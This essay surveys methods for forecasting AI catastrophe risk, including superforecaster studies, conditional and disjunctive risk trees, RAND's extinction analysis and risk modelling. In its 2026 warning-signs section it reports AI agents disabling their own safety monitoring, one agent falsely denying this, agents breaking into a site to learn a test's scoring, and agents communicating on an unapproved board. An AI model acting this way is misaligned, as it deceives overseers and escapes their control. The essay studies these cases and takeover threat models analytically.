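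Seven of the superforecasters also considered four of the events together: the million deaths, the lockout, the pathogen and the power-seeking AI. Each event either happens or doesn't, so there are 16 possible combinations, exactly one of which will occur. The forecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction if it occurred. By then their average estimate of the overall risk had risen to 0.94%, largely because two of them had roughly quadrupled theirs. If all four events happened, the group's estimate would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%, which is still lower than the estimate the experts had already given.

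### Small samples and one-minute forecasts

With eight superforecasters, and only four to six experts per question, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues ask readers not to put much weight on the ranking and present it mainly as a demonstration of the method.

The first round of ratings was especially unreliable. The superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and their scores for the 2030 questions barely correlated (0.03) with their later ones. They all gave the question about deep-learning revenue a value of zero, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the next round. Events in the two months between the surveys may explain part of the change. To represent the experts in the first round, the institute used colleagues who knew their views well, which worked badly for the 2030 questions. One question,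 about AI buying goods on its own, had been picked at random from the bottom half of the list as a check, and the experts ranked it second. The first round may therefore have eliminated better questions than some of those it kept.

The method is also labor-intensive. It took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to be interviewed. Language models could do some of this work. Molly describes a small contest in 2023 in which people judged questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 to be more informative, on average, than the human participants' questions.

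Molly also objects to giving everyone the same tree. Someone who thinks institutional competence determines how every crisis turns out may see two questions about different crises as nearly the same, while someone who judges each government separately needs both. Molly suggests having people forecast on each other's trees to find out whether they disagree about the probabilities or about which events matter.

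### What the two sides expected to learn by 2030

The same eight superforecasters had already taken part in a longer exchange with people who were worried about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration" in which 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks in spring 2023 trying to find the source of their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

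The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

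The participants also looked for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration, so such a finding would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if several more years of progress passed without these abilities appearing. Yet for the typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

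Such effects are small for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster can't expect to end up more or less worried, because the possible rises and falls in their estimate cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 20%, and would move to 30% if some event happened and to 10% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% would move to 1.5% or 0.5%. Both give the event an even chance. The gap between them is now 19 points. It would be 28.5 points if the event happened and 9.5 if it didn't, which still averages 19. The gap can shrink on average only if the two disagree about how likely the event is. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about AI's near future while disagreeing about extinction.

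Individual participants still expected to learn something by 2030. At least half of each group had a question whose answer they expected to be at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. For example, a question would be at the low end of that range for a concerned participant who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and an event a 20% chance, and who would lower the 25% to 6.2% if the event happened or raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. But the two groups mostly wanted answers to different questions, with the concerned group interested in progress in alignment research and the sceptics in lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Neither group thought it would learn much from the economic effects of AI over the next few years or from many of the usual measures of AI progress.

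The bigger disagreements were about the long run. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were closer on the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Such outcomes included a halving of the population or widespread misery as well as extinction. Questions that resolve by 2030 can't test most of these long-run forecasts. If one side's forecasts for 2030 turn out better, that will be evidence about its judgement, but only indirect evidence about 2100.

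One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg et al. think this is mostly because people expect trusted colleagues to respond to new evidence, though some may simply follow their peers. A group whose members are all waiting for one another may react late, which is a weakness of using this question as a warning sign.

### How short-term forecasts have turned out

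By late 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their probabilities with the results on three AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
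| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Together they are little stronger as evidence than a single result, because they all reflect the same surge in language models. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

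Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. The median expert thought machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. A more direct test of the two groups will come in 2030, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

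Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, most predictions in a separate survey were close, though respondents underestimated AI's score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts who regularly answer new questions about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A year later, in November 2026, mathematicians had a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. The median forecast made such a result more likely than not by 2040, but if that probability is spread evenly over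 the period, it implies only about a 4% chance within the first year.

The panel also underestimated AI progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's median forecast of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 for the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

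So far these forecasts are mostly about what AI will be able to do, and the panel's early rounds did not connect them to the risk of catastrophe. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the team wrote that it would include some questions about risk later. Making a question easy to score can also change what it measures. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute for treating panelists' predictions of how the panel would later judge AI progress as probabilities of the progress itself. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

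### The warning signs at the end of 2026

Several events of 2026 come close to the warning signs in the conditional trees study. The table applies the study's detailed criteria, which are often looser or stricter than the questions' short descriptions.

| Warning sign | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | Almost certainly met |
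| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | AI has shown the behaviour; whether developers' response counts is arguable |
| AI buys goods on its own | 2030 | Unclear; a million users of products that make complex purchases would be enough |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | None of the year's known AI incidents comes close |
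| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | Not met |

The deception question is met if a company investigates something its AI did and reports that the AI "may have acted" deceptively, including by concealment. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that, in two cases, OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

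The experts had given this event a 66% chance and expected it to raise their estimates of extinction risk by only about a tenth. The superforecasters had given it a 32% chance and said it would roughly triple theirs. If they meant what they said, several of them should now be noticeably more worried, but they may not be. In the institute's study of biological risk, forecasts barely changed after AI passed a milestone that experts had said would raise the risk fivefold.

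The power-seeking question has two parts. An AI that cost at least $5 million to develop must do something on a list that includes hacking and evading its developers' controls, and the developers must then try to disable or destroy it. The first part happened in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board.

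The second part is harder to judge. OpenAI's September pause in work on its most capable models lasted only 11 days, and someone applying the criteria strictly would probably not count a temporary pause as an attempt to disable a system. The agents' motive also matters, though the criteria don't include it. METR thought the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, which is less alarming than seeking power for its own sake.

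The experts' most informative question is whether an aligned artificial general intelligence will exist by 2070. To count, an AI must pass certain tests of knowledge and programming, and safety researchers must be confident that it is not just pretending to be aligned. Current models can probably pass the tests, which date from the early 2020s, so the question now depends mostly on alignment. In an October 2026 review, METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

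The same review bears on the question that the sceptics and the concerned group expected to bring their views slightly closer together, which is whether METR or a similar group will find by 2030 that AI models can spread and survive on their own. The concerned participants said they would be less worried if no such group found this. METR's best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so it probably did not think those models could spread and survive on their own yet.

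## Trees meant to cover every route to an AI catastrophe

An estimate of the total risk from AI has to cover every route to catastrophe, whereas a warning sign can be useful even if it concerns only one. Carlsmith's six premises describe one route, in which AI systems seek power, and leave out others, such as people misusing AI that obeys them. In 2026 a team at the AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, published a tree meant to cover every route. Anyone can enter their own probabilities on the team's website and see the total risk.

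The team wanted a structure that people could share however much they disagreed about AI. It cited the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it above 99.99%. Because they may agree on little except mathematics, the team tried to use only divisions that are true by definition, such as "one AI or several".

### The four splits

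A user first chooses a danger and a period, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years. The tree then divides the possible futures four times:

1. AI either makes the catastrophe more likely or does not. AI can do so by creating a new danger or by worsening an old one, for example by helping someone design a biological weapon.
2. If AI makes it more likely, the danger comes mainly from one AI or from several. It counts as coming from one if that system affects the risk more than all the others combined.
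3. If it comes from one AI, that system either has an internal model of the danger or does not. A missile-warning system that a nuclear power trusts to retaliate automatically could start a catastrophic war without any such model.
4. If the AI has a model, it either expects its actions to bring about the catastrophe or does not. An AI that expects the catastrophe need not want it, since it might accept human extinction as a side effect. An AI that does not expect it has made a mistake.

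These splits produce five final branches. The user gives each branch a probability and estimates the risk of catastrophe if that branch happens. The numbers below are invented.

| Branch | Chance of this branch | Risk in this branch | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not raise the risk | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Several AIs | 50% × 50% = 25% | 12% | 3% |
| One AI, no model of the danger | 50% × 50% × 20% = 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
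| One AI that expects the catastrophe | 50% × 50% × 80% × 50% = 10% | 50% | 5% |
| One AI that has a model but does not expect it | 50% × 50% × 80% × 50% = 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.5% |

Building the tree led the team to consider it much more likely that powerful, well-meaning AI systems would make mistakes, a possibility its members had not thought much about before. They compared people who doubt this to a chimpanzee who reasons that because humans are clever enough to reach the Moon, they would never be stupid enough to change the climate of their own planet.

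The first split is easy to misread, and the team admits that it struggled to define it. Suppose AI prevents wars that would have carried a 5% risk of catastrophe but adds a 3% risk of a takeover. This future belongs in the first branch because AI has lowered the overall risk, even though AI might still cause the catastrophe. A forecaster who considers only nuclear war and natural disasters for that branch will leave out the risk of a takeover.

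The team's guide also describes the branches as both independent and mutually exclusive, which is impossible for events with non-zero probabilities. In the example, "one AI" and "several AIs" each have a 50% chance once AI raises the risk. If they were independent, there would be a 25% chance of both, but mutually exclusive events can't happen together. The mistake does not affect the total, because calculating it does not require the branches to be independent.

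### Finding the numbers that matter

The website calculates how much the total changes when the user changes each number. In the example, raising the risk from several AIs from 12% to 22% adds 2.5 percentage points to the total, because that branch has a 25% chance. Raising the chance that AI makes a catastrophe more likely from 50% to 60% adds 1.7 points. A ten-point increase in the chance that a single AI dominates adds only 0.7.

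By this measure, the most important number is the 2% risk in the first branch, since adding ten points to it would add five to the total. But the forecaster may be confident that the 2% is correct to within a point, in which case the total could change by at most half a point. If the same forecaster thinks the 50% risk from an AI that expects the catastrophe could be anything from 20% to 80%, the total could move by up to three points in either direction. The website therefore lets people enter ranges too, and shows how much narrowing each one would narrow the range of the total. One setting treats errors in the numbers as independent, which probably makes the total look too certain, because someone who has underestimated the danger in one branch may well have underestimated it in the others.

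Another tool compares two people's trees to find the sources of their disagreement. In the team's example, A puts the risk at 10% if there are several AIs, and B puts it at 15%. Adopting B's estimate would raise A's total by 2.2 points, while adopting A's would lower B's total by 2.4 points. The effects differ because the two give the branch different chances, which the figures imply are 44% for A and 48% for B. Agreeing on a number widens the gap between the totals when the person with the higher total had given the lower risk on that point.

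Users can also compare their trees with preset trees for well-known people. The presets use numbers that AI generated from these people's public statements. The people have not endorsed the numbers, so a comparison may reveal little about what they actually think.

### Splits that readers found irrelevant

Several readers thought the tree split the future in the wrong places. One thought the risk had nothing to do with whether a superintelligent AI has a model of existential catastrophe, and suspected that the team had added this split to answer LeCun. The team replied that it wanted to include older and simpler kinds of AI, which can be dangerous without understanding what they are doing.

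The same reader wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, whether today's alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take the risk of extinction seriously. Another reader's estimate depended mostly on how hard alignment is and whether countries agree to a strong ban on dangerous AI development. The team replied that any shared structure will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others. Users can skip a split by entering a number for the whole branch above it.

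A tree that leaves out a factor such as a treaty can still give the right total if the forecaster allows for that factor when estimating the risk in each branch, but the tree will be hard to update. A treaty would change the risk in four of the five branches, so if countries signed one, the forecaster would have to estimate all four again. If the tree instead split first on whether there is a treaty, the forecaster would only have to set the probability of a treaty to 100%.

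### Earlier trees and lists

An earlier tree by Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, covers fewer futures in more detail. Both had worked on the fault tree for false nuclear alarms. Here they considered only superintelligence that arises when an AI repeatedly improves itself, gains a decisive advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a catastrophe. An "and" gate joins six conditions:

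- it is possible for AI to become superintelligent in this way;
- people build an AI that can start the process;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought most of the inputs too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The tree can still help people look for precautions, because preventing any one of the six conditions closes the route. Barrett and Baum linked the conditions to measures such as review boards for risky research, restrictions built into the AI, and other AI systems that stop it from gaining power. Some measures could have opposite effects in different parts of the tree. For example, technology that enhances human abilities might help people keep up with AI, but the enhanced people might also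 build a dangerous AI.

The tree also defines catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith's argument does, because Barrett and Baum assumed, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Estimates based on the two models would therefore measure different things.

Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) to answer critics who thought that AI risk depended on a long chain of events. He argued that many different routes could each lead to catastrophe, so blocking one does not make people safe. He described four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage. In one, companies and governments gradually hand over more of the economy to AI because doing so is profitable. He noted that the four can occur together, since an AI that had gained power gradually might then find a way to increase it suddenly.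 Their probabilities therefore cannot simply be added up, though he did not intend the list for that purpose.

Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) extends this approach to other parts of the problem, including how an AI might become dangerously capable, how it might gain the freedom to act, and when it might turn against people. It also covers AI that falls short of superintelligence but has some crucial dangerous ability. Alternatives at each stage can raise the probability of catastrophe considerably, even if every stage is required. Suppose a catastrophe needs three independent stages, and each can happen in only one way, with a 30% probability. The chance of all three is 2.7%. If each stage can instead happen in three independent ways, each with a 30% probability, the chance rises to 28%.

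### The multiple-stage fallacy in reverse

Listing many routes to an outcome can make it look too likely, just as listing many stages can make it look too unlikely. If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

or 65%. But people find it hard to judge very small probabilities, and a cautious forecaster may say 10% when the evidence supports only 1%. With 1% for each route, the total is 9.6%. None of the ten answers need look unreasonable by itself, and a forecaster who wants a high total can always add more routes. Treating the routes as independent also makes the total too high if they share a cause, like the steps in the hard and easy worlds.

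People rarely write out such a calculation for AI. More often they say that the argument for danger is disjunctive and leave the listener to assume that the total probability must be high. But many routes can still have a low total probability, since ten routes with a probability of 0.1% each add up to only about 1%.

The AI Safety Camp's tree partly avoids the problem. Its branches are mutually exclusive, so the total risk is a weighted average of the risks in each branch and can't exceed the highest of them. As with the Metaculus questions about causes, dividing a branch more finely does not raise the total. The total would still be too high if the risk in many branches were overestimated.

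### What AI would need to cause extinction

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of the last step, in which an AI that is trying to kill everyone succeeds. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team tried to disprove this by examining three means AI might use.

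| Means | Could it kill everyone? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all of the more than 12,000 warheads | Too little soot and fallout, and people live in too many places |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly, with a combination of several | Reaching communities that isolate themselves |
| Changing the climate | Yes, with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide | Secretly making a few hundred million tonnes |

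The researchers also concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of physical systems such as chemical plants, persuaded people to help while hiding its plan, and kept working after society collapsed. But they thought someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps by accident.

These conclusions conflict with the AI Safety Camp team's new concern about mistakes. If an AI can cause extinction only by aiming at it, the branches in which the AI has no model of the danger or does not expect it should add almost nothing to extinction risk. Setting both branches to zero in the example lowers the total from 10.5% to 9%. But a mistake that permanently ruined civilisation without killing everyone would still be an existential catastrophe.

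The three means are not exhaustive, and judging each separately may understate the danger. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. If a second attack killed the same share of the survivors, about 80 would be left.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control of the world would not need to hurry or to use any of these means. It could order some people to kill the rest, and it would have billions of years to finish. If so, secrecy and isolated communities would be much smaller obstacles. But this argument assumes that the AI has already taken control, so it applies only to the last step. A forecaster still has to estimate the chance of a takeover, on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most.

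### Borrowing from safety engineers

Other researchers are adapting engineers' methods to smaller AI disasters that may happen often enough to measure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply these methods mainly to cyberattacks. They classify attacks by attacker, target and method, choose the most important combinations, and build a separate model for each. The expected yearly damage is

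number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They divide the chance of success further into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and avoiding detection. Specialists can estimate these steps more easily than the total damage from AI. Each specialist gives a most likely value and a range, first for attackers who use little or no AI and then for attackers whose AI reaches a certain score on a test. A computer then combines the ranges by random sampling, as in the reactor study.

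Suppose 100 groups each attempt four attacks a year. An attack has three steps with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, so 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected damage is $40 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attacks per group to six, and the three probabilities to 60%, 50% and 20%. If each success still costs $5 million, the expected damage rises to $270 million a year, even though none of these numbers has more than doubled.

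The fault trees for reactors relied on failure records for pumps and valves. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, and that the system may find new ways to fail. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They therefore ask assessors to choose from broad probability bands, often a factor of ten wide, instead of giving exact figures.

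*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop where 22 experts discussed what such models still lack, reports that most models treat their inputs as independent, even though an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Correcting this quickly becomes difficult as inputs are added, because five inputs form ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs form 45. Most models also describe one attack against fixed defences, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

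Because nobody can model every combination of attacker, target and method, the experts thought many results were lower bounds. A lower bound may be enough to choose between precautions, but it can't establish that a system is safe.

Most of these models cover harms far smaller than existential catastrophe. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control eventually, but exclude harms that spread slowly through society. Jackson and colleagues cover only misuse and some kinds of loss of control. Researchers can't test a forecast of extinction against later losses, as they can with cyber damage, although the data on cyber damage are poor. Cybersecurity also has a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and loss of control has nothing similar. The law gives companies little reason to model worse events, since California's rules for advanced AI already treat an event with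 more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic.

Researchers who follow the path all the way to extinction tend to avoid numerical estimates. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace routes from a first failure to extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment, but deliberately estimate no probability. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, because showing that AI could cause a disaster does not show that nobody would survive or that the survivors could not recover.

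Many of the workshop's experts favoured several models over a single comprehensive one. If the same precaution helps most in models with different structures, a government can have more confidence in choosing it, even if the estimates of total risk differ. Individual forecasters can also compare models. The person in the earlier example, whose tree gave 10.5%, might build a second tree that splits only on whether there is a treaty. They might estimate a 3% risk with a treaty (25% likely) and a 16% risk without one (75% likely), for a total of 12.75%. At least one of the two sets of answers must be wrong, and finding out why they differ may be more useful than either total.

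### Harms that build up

A forecaster using a tree has to assign each catastrophe to one branch, but some catastrophes may have no main cause. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption worsen one another and gradually weaken the institutions people rely on. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

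Suppose three such harms are independent and each has a 30% chance of becoming severe. The chance of collapse is 0.1% if at most one does, 1% if two do and 20% if all three do. The total risk is then

0.784 × 0.1% + 0.189 × 1% + 0.027 × 20% = 0.8%

Two thirds of the risk comes from the 2.7% of futures in which all three harms become severe. An analyst who studied each harm separately, assuming the other two stayed mild, would never find a risk above 0.1%.

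A tree can have a branch for every combination of harms, as in the calculation above. The superforecasters who rated warning signs of extinction did this with four events and 16 combinations. But ten harms have 1,024 combinations, and their order and timing may matter too. Bayesian networks handle many related causes better, but a standard one can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent two harms that keep worsening each other. A modeller can get around this by including a separate copy of each harm for every year, but must then estimate many more probabilities.

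Most accumulative catastrophes would fall under the "several AIs" branch of the AI Safety Camp's tree, because that branch includes how people react to AI systems as well as what the systems do. The forecaster has to estimate the risk from all these catastrophes with one number, without further help from the tree, so how well they are covered depends on whether the forecaster remembers to include them.

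### Belief and plausibility

The probabilities of a tree's branches must add up to 100%, so a forecaster can't leave some probability unassigned to represent ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) thinks this is a bad fit for a subject people know little about. He proposes two further measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence that it won't from 100%.

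His example is a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the three visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. The belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. Someone asked for a probability might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars. The gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6, the share of sides that are hidden.

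Lohn applies this to the sceptics and concerned experts who tried in 2023 to find the source of their disagreement about AI. The two groups could in principle have had the same belief, even though their probabilities were very different.

| | Evidence for catastrophe (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
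| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it. With these numbers, the groups would disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. Lohn doubts that this was their only disagreement, because their arguments suggest that their beliefs also differed, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

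The method has trouble combining opinions. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another, working independently, is 20% certain. If the rest of each expert's answer represents ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If it represents certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming. He also accepts that people may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

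Defenders of trees can answer that a person who has to act still needs something like a probability. Suppose a star on Lohn's die would cost someone $60, and insurance against it costs $22. If the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the chance of a star is 1/3, the expected loss is $20 and the insurance is not worth buying. If each hidden side is equally likely to have a star or be blank, the chance is 5/12, the expected loss is $25 and the insurance is worth buying. Belief and plausibility give expected losses of $10 and $40. Because $22 lies between them, the decision depends on the hidden sides, and the two figures do not settle it. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side of the question.
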